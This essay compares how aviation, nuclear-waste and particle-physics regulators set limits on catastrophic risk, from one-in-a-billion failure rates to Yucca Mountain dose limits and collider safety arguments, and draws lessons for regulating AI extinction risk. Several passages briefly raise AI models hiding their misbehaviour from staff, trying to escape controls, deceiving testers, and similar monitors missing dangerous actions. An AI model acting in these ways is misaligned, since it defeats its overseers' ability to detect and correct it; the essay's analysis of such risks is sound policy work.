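### Why the limit is workable

No manufacturer can test an aircraft long enough to observe a failure rate of one in a billion. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 30 years of flying by every airline in the world. Instead, as in a nuclear safety case, engineers multiply the failure rates of components, which they know from long experience. Two pumps that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours.

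But a fire, a bird strike or a mechanic making the same mistake on both pumps could disable them at once, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such common causes. Hidden failures are also dangerous, because if one pump has stopped working and nobody has noticed, the failure of the other would cause a disaster.

The 2024 rule therefore adds two limits for catastrophes that require two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present can be at most 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the second failure, given the first, can be at most about 1 in 100,000 per hour. Just meeting both limits would give a chance of about one in 100 million per hour, ten times the one-in-a-billion limit, so the manufacturer has to do better on at least one of them. The FAA cites the loss of a Lauda Air jet over Thailand, caused by a hidden failure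 and a second, active one in the thrust reverser system. Regulators afterwards required a third lock, so that the same catastrophe would take three failures.

Accidents also show which assumptions were wrong. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California, killing all 88 people on board, because a poorly lubricated part of the tail controls had worn out. US investigators recommended that the FAA revise its certification rules to deal with wear. The 2024 rule requires an aircraft's maintenance programme to include the inspections that catch such faults, though most of the industry was already doing this by then.

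The loss from an air crash is limited, and it falls mostly on people who chose to fly. When an Air India jet crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, only one of the 242 people on board survived. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), airliner accidents killed an average of 173 passengers and crew and 2.2 people on the ground each year from 2020 to 2024. Even after the worst crash, other aircraft keep flying, and their designers can use what investigators learn.

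### When the hazard is in the wrong category

All of this depends on classifying failures correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, the crews could not regain control, and 346 people died.

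Major failures are exempt from the ban on single failures, and their limit is 10,000 times looser than the limit for catastrophic ones. A more accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have corrected the assumption about the pilots. Congress later passed a law calling for clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, which the FAA implemented in its 2024 guidance.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a model's misbehaviour as a nuisance because it assumes staff will notice and shut the model down. The assessment would then depend on how fast people react and whether the model has hidden what it is doing.

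### One in a billion of what?

Even in aviation, the choice of unit is debatable. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers to measure risk per hour, because time exposed to a risk relates best to people's lives. But Boeing, quoted in Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type*, reports that accidents correlate more closely with departures.

The unit used to measure risk can decide whether a design passes. Suppose a fault matters only at landing and has a 1 in 300 million chance of causing a crash each time. The same risk per landing works out to about 3.3 in a billion per flight hour on one-hour flights, which is over the limit, and about 0.33 in a billion on ten-hour flights, which is under it.

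For AI the choice matters far more. Suppose that developers release 20 advanced models a year, that a million copies run around the clock, and that people make a billion requests a day. A limit of one catastrophe in a billion then permits very different yearly totals:

| Unit | Permitted catastrophes per year |
|---|---|
| Year of the whole industry's activity | 1 in a billion |
| Model released | 1 in 50 million |
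| Hour of operation per copy | About 9 |
| Request | About 365 |

If the catastrophe is extinction, the last two limits are absurdly high. Keeping the yearly risk at one in a billion would require a limit of about 3 in 10^21 per request.

The right unit also depends on how the disaster would happen. A limit per use makes some sense if the worry is that someone will use a model to design a pathogen, since more requests mean more chances. But if a model might have acquired dangerous goals in training, a limit per model fits better because every copy would have the same flaw. A model could also do serious harm inside the company before its release, when it has no customers.

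A yearly limit for the whole industry would cover every case, including risk that builds up over many releases. But a regulator would have to divide that limit among companies and models, much as the British divided theirs among 100 imagined failures, and would not know how many models there will be.

### What could carry over to AI

Concorde's regulators had an accident record to start from, but there is no such record for extinction, so "no worse than before" gives no usable number. AI companies compare new models with a baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that the baseline may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. Each model can look barely more dangerous than the last while the total risk keeps rising. The aviation limit has stayed the same since the 1960s, so a slightly worse aircraft does not loosen the standard for the next one.

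Data on components are also limited. Ziosi and colleagues note that many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which favour cases that attract attention, and that many safeguards have little or no track record in real use. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would be risky even if the rates were known. If two monitoring systems each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, together they miss one in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful when both are built on similar models.

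Aviation's methods for failures that nobody can quantify look more promising. Manufacturers could rarely prove that a jammed flight control was extremely improbable, so the FAA now requires them to assume that the jam will happen, for almost the whole flight, and show that the aircraft can still land. Too many factors affect emergency evacuations to estimate a probability of failure, so the FAA requires particular equipment and reliability tests instead. For complex software, manufacturers may rely on a disciplined development process that checks the design against stated requirements.

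An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to assume that a model will try to escape its controls, and to show that the attempt would fail. It could also forbid any design in which one failed safeguard is enough to cause a catastrophe. The regulator could set both rules without estimating the probability of extinction or taking a view on the value of future people. The software method is harder to apply to AI, because developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and there may be no detailed requirements to check it against.

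Both rules can still fail if the developer has misjudged what the model can do, as Boeing misjudged how pilots would react. After two crashes, regulators grounded the 737 MAX and Boeing redesigned the software. Nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction, so an AI regulator would have to learn from smaller accidents. Those would help only if they happened before the catastrophe and had the same causes.

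## Nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain: a limit for a million years

The worst leaks from a nuclear waste repository may come hundreds of thousands of years after it is sealed, so American regulators had to set a limit for one without an accident record to learn from. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as the only candidate site for burying used reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste. A 1992 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set radiation limits for the site that were "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, the federal government's scientific adviser. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the resulting standard was the first federal attempt to regulate public health up to a million years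 ahead.

### A limit that ended before the danger

The Academy's report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), recommended judging the repository at the time of greatest risk, which might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial. Its committee thought the rock would stay predictable enough for such calculations for about a million years, but that nobody could extrapolate human behaviour with confidence for more than a few hundred. The committee declined to say how much risk was acceptable, because it considered that a question of public policy.

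EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) limited the dose from the waste to 15 millirem a year for a highly exposed neighbour of the site, but only for the first 10,000 years. The average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. EPA estimated that 15 millirem carries a risk of fatal cancer of 8.6 in a million, close to the 1 in 100,000 that British regulators chose as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. For later times, the Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, had to calculate and publish the highest dose, but no limit applied.

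EPA pointed out that it used a 10,000-year limit for other long-lived hazardous waste, as did many foreign programmes for nuclear waste, and it doubted that computer models were of much use beyond that point. But the Department of Energy expected the waste containers to stay essentially intact for well over 10,000 years, and the radiation dose to peak hundreds of thousands of years in the future. The rule gave full weight to harm in the first 10,000 years and none to harm after that, when most of the harm was likely to happen.

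Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year cut-off. It reasoned that Congress had told EPA to follow the Academy's advice, and that EPA had adopted a 10,000-year limit even though the Academy had expressly rejected one. The court did not decide what people today owe to later generations. EPA could either write a new rule or ask Congress for permission to depart from the advice.

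People who might drink contaminated water in 200,000 years could not bring such a case, so the court relied on Ed Goedhart, who lived in Amargosa Valley, eighteen miles from the mountain. It held that living next to land where the government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of radioactive waste was already enough of an injury to sue.

### Why EPA loosened the limit with time

EPA's 2005 proposal, published under the same title, kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 350 millirem a year from then until one million years. EPA based the new limit on natural radiation, estimating that residents of Amargosa Valley received 350 millirem a year less than residents of Colorado. A future valley resident who received the full 350 millirem from the repository would therefore be exposed to no more radiation than a Coloradan today. Commenters criticized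 the comparison as arbitrary, and the estimates of indoor radon were hard to settle, partly because about 90% of the valley's residents lived in mobile homes.

The final 2008 rule dropped this reasoning and lowered the later limit to 100 millirem. International bodies recommend that members of the public receive no more than this from all man-made sources other than medicine.

| Version | Limit for the first 10,000 years | Limit from 10,000 to 1 million years | Yearly risk of fatal cancer at the later limit |
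|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 millirem a year | None | No maximum |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem a year | 350 millirem a year | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 2008 rule | 15 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year | About 1 in 17,000 |

The proposed limit would have allowed twice the yearly risk that British regulators call unacceptable for a member of the public. The final limit is within the British one but allows almost seven times as much risk as EPA's limit for the first 10,000 years.

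EPA's main reason for loosening the limit was uncertainty. It modelled a hypothetical repository that leaked just enough to give an average dose of 15 millirem after 10,000 years, then followed the same leak to its peak. The gap between the low and high estimates grew about a hundredfold. EPA concluded that models could not meaningfully distinguish between small differences in dose over such periods, so a limit of 15 millirem would require more than science could provide. Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, supported a higher later limit in personal testimony to the Senate. He said the rule already made pessimistic assumptions about who would be exposed, and that extending the 15 millirem limit to a million years risked adding more caution to them.

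EPA's 2005 proposal also considered what one generation owes another, citing four principles from the National Academy of Public Administration, an American advisory body. Under these principles, every generation is a trustee for those that follow; concrete near-term hazards take priority over hypothetical distant ones; no generation should deprive later ones of a quality of life comparable to its own; and actions that realistically threaten irreversible or catastrophic harm should not be taken unless a countervailing need of present or future people justifies them.

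The proposal also drew on KASAM, Sweden's national council for nuclear waste, which argued that moral responsibility shrinks as uncertainty grows. In KASAM's view, we owe the next five or six generations, who span roughly 150 years, a quality of life equal to ours. We owe the following five or six the means to meet their basic needs. For generations after that, our only duty is not to jeopardise their possibilities for life.

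By 2008 EPA was more cautious in its claims about obligations to future generations. It accepted that an obligation exists, but saw no consensus on what it is, how long it lasts or whether it changes with time. It described the protection for the two periods as "comparable, if not identical".

### Objections to the looser limit

EPA's *Response to Comments* (2008) reproduces many complaints that the proposal was unfair to later generations. Nevada quoted EPA's own 2001 rule, in which the agency called it a fundamental principle not to impose burdens on future generations that "we ourselves are not willing to assume". Others said the proposal would allow the deaths of people who had no say in the decision and received no benefit from it. One commenter objected that EPA had never identified any harm to people today from keeping the stricter limit.

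The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American research group, pointed out that 350 millirem was three and a half times what the public was allowed to receive from any human activity except medicine. EPA had also proposed to compare the limit with the median projected dose, which ignores how bad the worst cases are. IEER noted in its *Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Proposed Rule for the Public* (2005) that the high end of the projections was about 2,000 millirem a year, and that a woman exposed to that dose for life would have about a 1 in 10 chance of dying of cancer as a result. It compared this risk to Russian roulette and asked for a constant limit of between 10 and 25 millirem.

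Some commenters thought the rule was strict enough or too strict. Three engineers from Berkeley observed that Americans were allowed more than 350 millirem of radiation from radon in their own homes. Richard Denning and Christopher Orton argued that a heavy burden of proof would harm the current generation by delaying the repository, leaving waste in less safe storage and holding back nuclear power as a replacement for fossil fuels.

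EPA gave way on two points, lowering the limit to 100 millirem and replacing the median with the average, which very high projections pull upwards. It refused to apply 15 millirem for the whole period, arguing that the Academy had left the choice to "social judgment" and that fairness between generations did not require the same number at all times. EPA also said that 100 millirem would not harm the quality of life of people in the distant future, since regulators around the world regard that level as safe for people now.

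This answers the charge that EPA was exposing later people to doses nobody would tolerate today, but it answers Nevada's objection less fully. The 100 millirem is meant to cover all man-made sources together, and EPA allotted all of it to one repository because it considered other sources near the mountain negligible. People living near a similar repository today would be protected by the 15-millirem limit.

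The argument from uncertainty is also weaker than it looks. If a model is too imprecise to separate a dose of 15 millirem from one of 100, it will be hard to use it to show that a repository meets the limit of 100. An AI company could likewise argue that a strict limit on extinction risk is meaningless because nobody can estimate that risk to within a factor of a hundred. EPA at least had a geological record going back millions of years to constrain its models. It also had a looser limit that people already lived with and regulators around the world considered safe, while no such limit exists for extinction risk.

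The million-year limit has never been used to decide whether a repository could open. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in June 2008 but moved to withdraw the application in 2010. Staff at the NRC, which would issue the licence, completed a safety evaluation in 2015. The project remains stalled, the waste is at 80 sites, and the government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments (Larson 2026, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*). In July 2026 the White House was looking for states willing to take the waste instead (Northey and Camacho 2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*). A week later Nevada's senators announced a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently (Portuondo 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*).

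### What a discount rate would have done

Like the British limits on individual risk, EPA's limits contain no discount rate. They apply to each year separately, so the 100-millirem limit covers a dose in the year 500,000 with no adjustment for how far in the future it occurs.

If EPA had added up deaths and discounted them at 1% a year, a death 10,000 years away would have counted for

1 / 1.01^10,000 ≈ 6 in 10^44

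of a death today. Killing 8 billion people at that date would count for about 5 in 10^34 of a single present death, and it would not be worth one cent to prevent. A cost-benefit analysis at this rate would find almost nothing wrong with a cheap container that failed after 2,000 years.

Lower discount rates only delay the problem. At 0.01% a year, a death 10,000 years from now still counts 37% as much as a death today, but a death 200,000 years from now counts only about 2 billionths as much. Any constant rate high enough to affect decisions within a human lifetime gives almost no weight to deaths in the period of greatest danger at Yucca Mountain.

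One commenter accused EPA of discounting the value of future generations anyway, by letting the limit rise. Treated as a discount, allowing 6.7 times the risk after 10,000 years amounts to only about 0.02% a year over that period, and the limit then stays the same for the remaining 990,000 years. EPA did cite advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which sets the field's standard recommendations, that regulators could give less weight to distant doses. But the commission based this advice on growing uncertainty, not on pure time preference, which would apply even without uncertainty. The commission also warned against reading such allowances as reduced protection for future people.

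### The hypothetical neighbour

EPA based the dose calculation on a hypothetical "reasonably maximally exposed individual" who lives about 18 kilometres south of the repository, above the most contaminated groundwater. This person drinks local water and eats local food as residents of Amargosa Valley do now. The Department of Energy must account for changes in geology and climate, but must assume that society, technology and human biology stay constant for the whole period.

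EPA therefore did not have to forecast how many people will live in Nevada in 300,000 years, or decide whether it is good that they exist. Its general 1985 standard for nuclear waste, by contrast, aimed for no more than 1,000 extra deaths worldwide over 10,000 years. Checking whether a repository meets that goal requires guessing the size and habits of the future population. The Academy advised against such a limit for Yucca Mountain and preferred one based on the risk to individuals.

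People with quite different views in population ethics can accept the dose limit. Those who hold the total view want future people to be healthy, and so do those with a mild person-affecting view, who care about everyone who will ever live but see no value in adding more people. The limit conflicts with the strict person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now and so gives no reason to restrict a dose 300,000 years away.

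The drawback is that the rule doesn't account for how many people are exposed. A dose of 100 millirem a year per person meets the limit whether 100 people receive it or a million. About one person would die from the radiation every 170 years in the first case, and about 58 people would die each year in the second.

Finland went further in avoiding assumptions about future people. As EPA described the Finnish rules in 2008, they limited the dose to 10 millirem a year for as long as human exposure was reasonably predictable, which meant at least several thousand years. After that, they limited how much radioactivity could escape from the repository. The later limit can be checked without assuming anything about who might be exposed, though the escaping radioactivity matters only because it might harm living things.

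### Why this fails for extinction

Like the British principles on nuclear waste, EPA's limit protects any people who live in the future but doesn't require that there be any. If humanity died out in 2100, no one in Amargosa Valley would actually receive a dose for the rest of the million years, and the repository would meet the limit.

Suppose an AI regulator copied the approach and required that nobody living in 2300 face more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from AI. A disaster in 2050 could break this rule if it left survivors with dangerous machines, but not if it killed everyone, because nobody would be alive in 2300 to face the risk. A separate limit on individual risk could protect the people alive in 2050, but it would count only their deaths.

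If the regulator added a requirement that somebody be alive in 2300, it would have to say why the existence of future people matters and how much risk to their existence is acceptable. EPA's approach avoided those questions. The regulator couldn't avoid them by imagining a person who would otherwise have been born, because people disagree about whether never being born is a loss to anyone.

Copying EPA's treatment of rare events would cause another problem. The Department of Energy may ignore any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance each year. This seems reasonable for a leak that harms one valley, but for extinction it would mean ignoring a yearly risk of just under 10 in a billion, which is more than the total of 8 in a billion that the one-sided calculation with 10^16 future lives allowed.

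KASAM's weakest duty, not to jeopardise later generations' possibilities for life, comes closer to covering extinction, which would end those possibilities. But KASAM attached no probability to this duty, and someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who will never exist could read it as protecting only people who will exist.

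## Physics experiments that might have destroyed the Earth

Physicists have had to judge whether an experiment might cause human extinction, first for the atomic bomb and later for particle colliders. Nuclear regulators never had to set a limit for that risk.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so one reaction might set off the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Hans Bethe, who later led the laboratory's theorists, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

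Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin shrank at temperatures that only much larger bombs could reach. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

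Häggström compares this caveat with one in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, said that further research was needed, and released it. Häggström presents the physicists' caveat as a doubt from before the first nuclear test, but the test took place in July 1945 and their report is dated August 1946. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it is unclear whether the physicists used exactly the same reasoning before the test. Teller did write in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. A 1979 study ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

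### Compton's three in a million

The 1946 report gives no probability. The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the world had been higher than that, but it was slightly lower. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

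The evidence for the figure is poor. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible, not just improbable. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is uncertain how much of the interview took place. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

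If Compton meant it, his limit was fairly strict. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. If he expected the bomb to save a million lives by shortening the war, and counted only people alive at the time, the break-even risk would have been about 1 in 2,300, more than a hundred times his limit. He may have been giving weight to the future of humanity, as the remark about the final curtain suggests, or he may just have picked a number that sounded small.

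### Gold nuclei and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start RHIC, a machine that collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. After alarmed letters and headlines, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the possible disasters. They finished by the end of September and found no reason for delay, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

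*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, covers three scenarios. A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. It might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might produce a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that converts the nuclei around it into more of itself. The physicists thought that known physics ruled out all three, but they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

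They found it in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with each other and with the Moon for billions of years. If nature has run an experiment N times without a disaster, the chance of disaster each time is unlikely to be much above 1/N. About 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe from which a change in empty space could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 in ten years, so the chance that it would trigger such a change is at most about

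(2 × 10^11) / 10^47 = 2 × 10^-36

Strangelets are harder to rule out by pointing to the Moon's survival. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws debris forward at great speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break apart before it did any harm. At RHIC two beams collide head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. The limit that the Moon's survival places on the risk depends on what Jaffe and colleagues assumed about a strangelet's speed and about which nuclei can produce one. It ranges from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, and on the most pessimistic assumptions there is no limit.

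Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked instead at rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would end up inside new stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the risk from RHIC to about 2 in a billion a year. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument, since a strangelet might decay before a star formed around it but still last long enough to be dangerous on Earth.

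Dar and colleagues called their bound of 2 in a billion per year "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But a yearly risk of 2 in a billion adds up to one over 500 million years. Kent objected that the bound shows only that RHIC would be unlikely to destroy the Earth early in that period.

### Black holes at the LHC

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN reaches much higher energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for its collisions of lead nuclei, leaving an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. They advised finding better arguments before the machine started.

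By 2008, most of the public worry was about black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed it in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost instantly. If they don't, those produced by cosmic rays should usually carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. If they also lose their charge, those from cosmic rays could fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from a collider might stay behind. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Any black hole able to consume the Earth before the Sun dies would already have destroyed such stars, yet astronomers observe many that are over a billion years old.

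Giddings and Mangano concluded that black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but they gave no probability. Mangano mentioned a figure below 10^-40 in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far larger than the estimate itself.

### Kent's reply

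Kent multiplied the RHIC bounds by a world population of 6 billion.

| Disaster and evidence | Highest risk over ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change in empty space, from cosmic rays | 2 in 10^36 | Practically none |
| Strangelets, from the Moon, favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Strangelets, from the Moon, cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
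| Strangelets, from exploding stars | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

These are upper bounds, not estimates, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. But a bound that is meant to reassure people by itself must do so even if the true risk equals the bound. He thought no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit below about ten deaths. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

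The Brookhaven physicists wrote in the first version of their report that bounds as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed the phrase, declined to say what risk was acceptable, and relied on their theoretical arguments. Kent found this scientifically adequate, but he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new approval based on the revised report. More broadly, he complained that nobody seemed ever to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. Laboratories relied on the personal standards of the scientists they chose to consult. He wanted limits to be agreed in advance, and the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

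Kent derived his own limit from British guidelines on nuclear waste, under which a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people is unacceptable. The same expected loss spread over everyone alive gives

(5 × 1 in a million) / 6 billion ≈ 10^-15 a year

To include future lives, Kent assumed a population of 10 billion for the next billion years, with each person living 100 years, which gives 10^17 lives in all. That is ten million times the number alive at once, so the limit falls to 10^-22 a year. Kent admitted that it is unclear who is harmed if those lives never happen. He also cited the guidelines' requirement of equal protection for future people, but that requirement, like the Yucca Mountain limit, covers only people who will exist.

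Even Kent's looser limit is over a thousand times stricter than the limit of 1.25 in a trillion obtained earlier by extending the British criterion for industrial sites. Both limits count only people who are already alive, but Kent started from a much stricter rule.

Most of the collider bounds either meet both of Kent's limits or fail both, so counting future people makes no difference. The bound from exploding stars is about two million times too high even for the looser limit, which counts only present lives, and the bound for empty space easily meets both. But Jaffe and colleagues thought Dar and colleagues had been too cautious about which collisions could make strangelets. They thought a more realistic bound was 1 in 10^21 over ten years, or about 10^-22 a year, which is far below the limit for present lives and right at the limit that includes future ones.

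Kent also discussed an "asteroid test", which officials at Brookhaven and CERN had considered. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of a large asteroid wiping out humanity, which is roughly one in a billion each year. The test does not require putting a value on the future, since the asteroid and the collider would destroy the same future. Kent objected that an unavoidable risk does not excuse an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

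He was less sure how to answer the complaint that he had ignored the benefits. Research at RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saved many future lives, and the small chance of that could easily exceed 10^-15. He replied that this could show that the risk was worth taking, but not that it was negligible, which is what the laboratory had told the public.

### Posner's price for extinction

The American judge Richard Posner tried to include the benefits in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner applied a simple cost-benefit framework to asteroids, collider accidents, climate change and bioterrorism, and concluded that all four deserved more attention. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. A hostile review in Mises Daily called this figure an unintentional reductio ad absurdum.

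The Harvard Crimson reported that Posner's estimate implied about 600 expected deaths from RHIC over a decade, or a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster. If the disaster is valued at a loss of $600 trillion, its expected cost is $60 million, so RHIC would be worth running if its scientific value, minus its other costs, exceeded that. The Harvard physicists the newspaper consulted unanimously rejected the calculation. Posner's probability was five times the upper bound that other physicists had derived from exploding stars, and they did not think the real risk was close to that bound.

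Posner's price for human extinction, $600 trillion, is just as debatable. It comes to only $100,000 for each of the 6 billion people then alive, even if future generations are worth nothing. In a talk about the book, reported by Reason, Posner valued a life at $7 million and put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, more than his price for the whole species. At $7 million each, the people alive in 2004 would be worth $42 quadrillion, and the expected cost of RHIC would rise 70-fold, from $60 million to $4.2 billion, without counting future generations.

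### When the safety argument is wrong

All these calculations take the physicists' bounds at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is a mistake, because a report can give the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

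Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(disaster) ≈ 1 in a billion + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility of error. Making the original calculation more precise, or lowering its result to one in a trillion, would hardly change the total.

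An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Experts have also been wrong when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

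The argument from exploding stars has about 30 steps, and if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The RHIC safety case did have a gap. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so we would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

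The weak point in this reasoning is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit nobody knows. It could be very low, because a mistake in a safety report does not make the danger real. Jaffe and colleagues similarly noted that the assumptions that would invalidate their cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Ord and colleagues reply that a very low value still needs an argument. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues add that even if there is a 90% chance that their own method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate in the example should rise to about one in 10 million.

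This matters for any threshold far below the error rate of the arguments meant to satisfy it. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, a developer would have to show the following:

| Threshold | Highest permitted chance of disaster if the argument is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1% | Any, since even certain disaster would add only 0.1% |
| 8 in a billion | 8 in a million |
| 10^-15 | 10^-12 |
| 10^-22 | 10^-19 |

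For AI, that chance could be large. If it were 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a safety case with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would leave a risk of about 5 in 100,000. That would meet the 1% threshold from the example counting only the living, but it is about 6,000 times too high for the threshold that included 10^16 future lives. To meet the stricter threshold, a developer would need three such arguments whose flaws were independent. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for layering arguments in roughly this way, but arguments about AI may share weaknesses, as similar monitoring systems do.

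A regulator can set a limit of 8 in a billion on moral grounds, but a single safety argument will not show that a system meets it without a separate reason to think disaster very unlikely.

### The record that AI lacks

Physicists had evidence about the risk from colliders, because cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature. Giddings and Mangano note that some cosmic rays hit the Earth with collision energies above 100 trillion electronvolts, about seven times the maximum of the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) adds that heavy nuclei have struck the Moon for billions of years at energies comparable to or higher than those in colliders. Physicists still had to allow for differences in speed between the particles produced in natural and collider collisions, and for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe a collision that had destroyed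 the Earth, but they had an enormous number of natural collisions to draw on.

Advanced AI has no natural precedent like the billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions used as evidence that collider experiments were safe. The safe use of earlier models is some evidence, but each new model may have abilities that the previous ones lacked. Häggström also warns that a capable model could deceive its testers, a problem that doesn't arise with nuclei. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore depend mostly on expert judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that relying on such judgment is normal when a decision can't wait, and that the worry about giving tiny probabilities too much weight hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities experts claim are "very far from tiny".

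## Giving future generations full weight

Kent's stricter limit for colliders counted each future life as much as a present one. The best-known argument for caring that much about extinction comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. He expected most people to think the opposite. Counting only deaths, they would be right, since in a population of 8 billion the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more.

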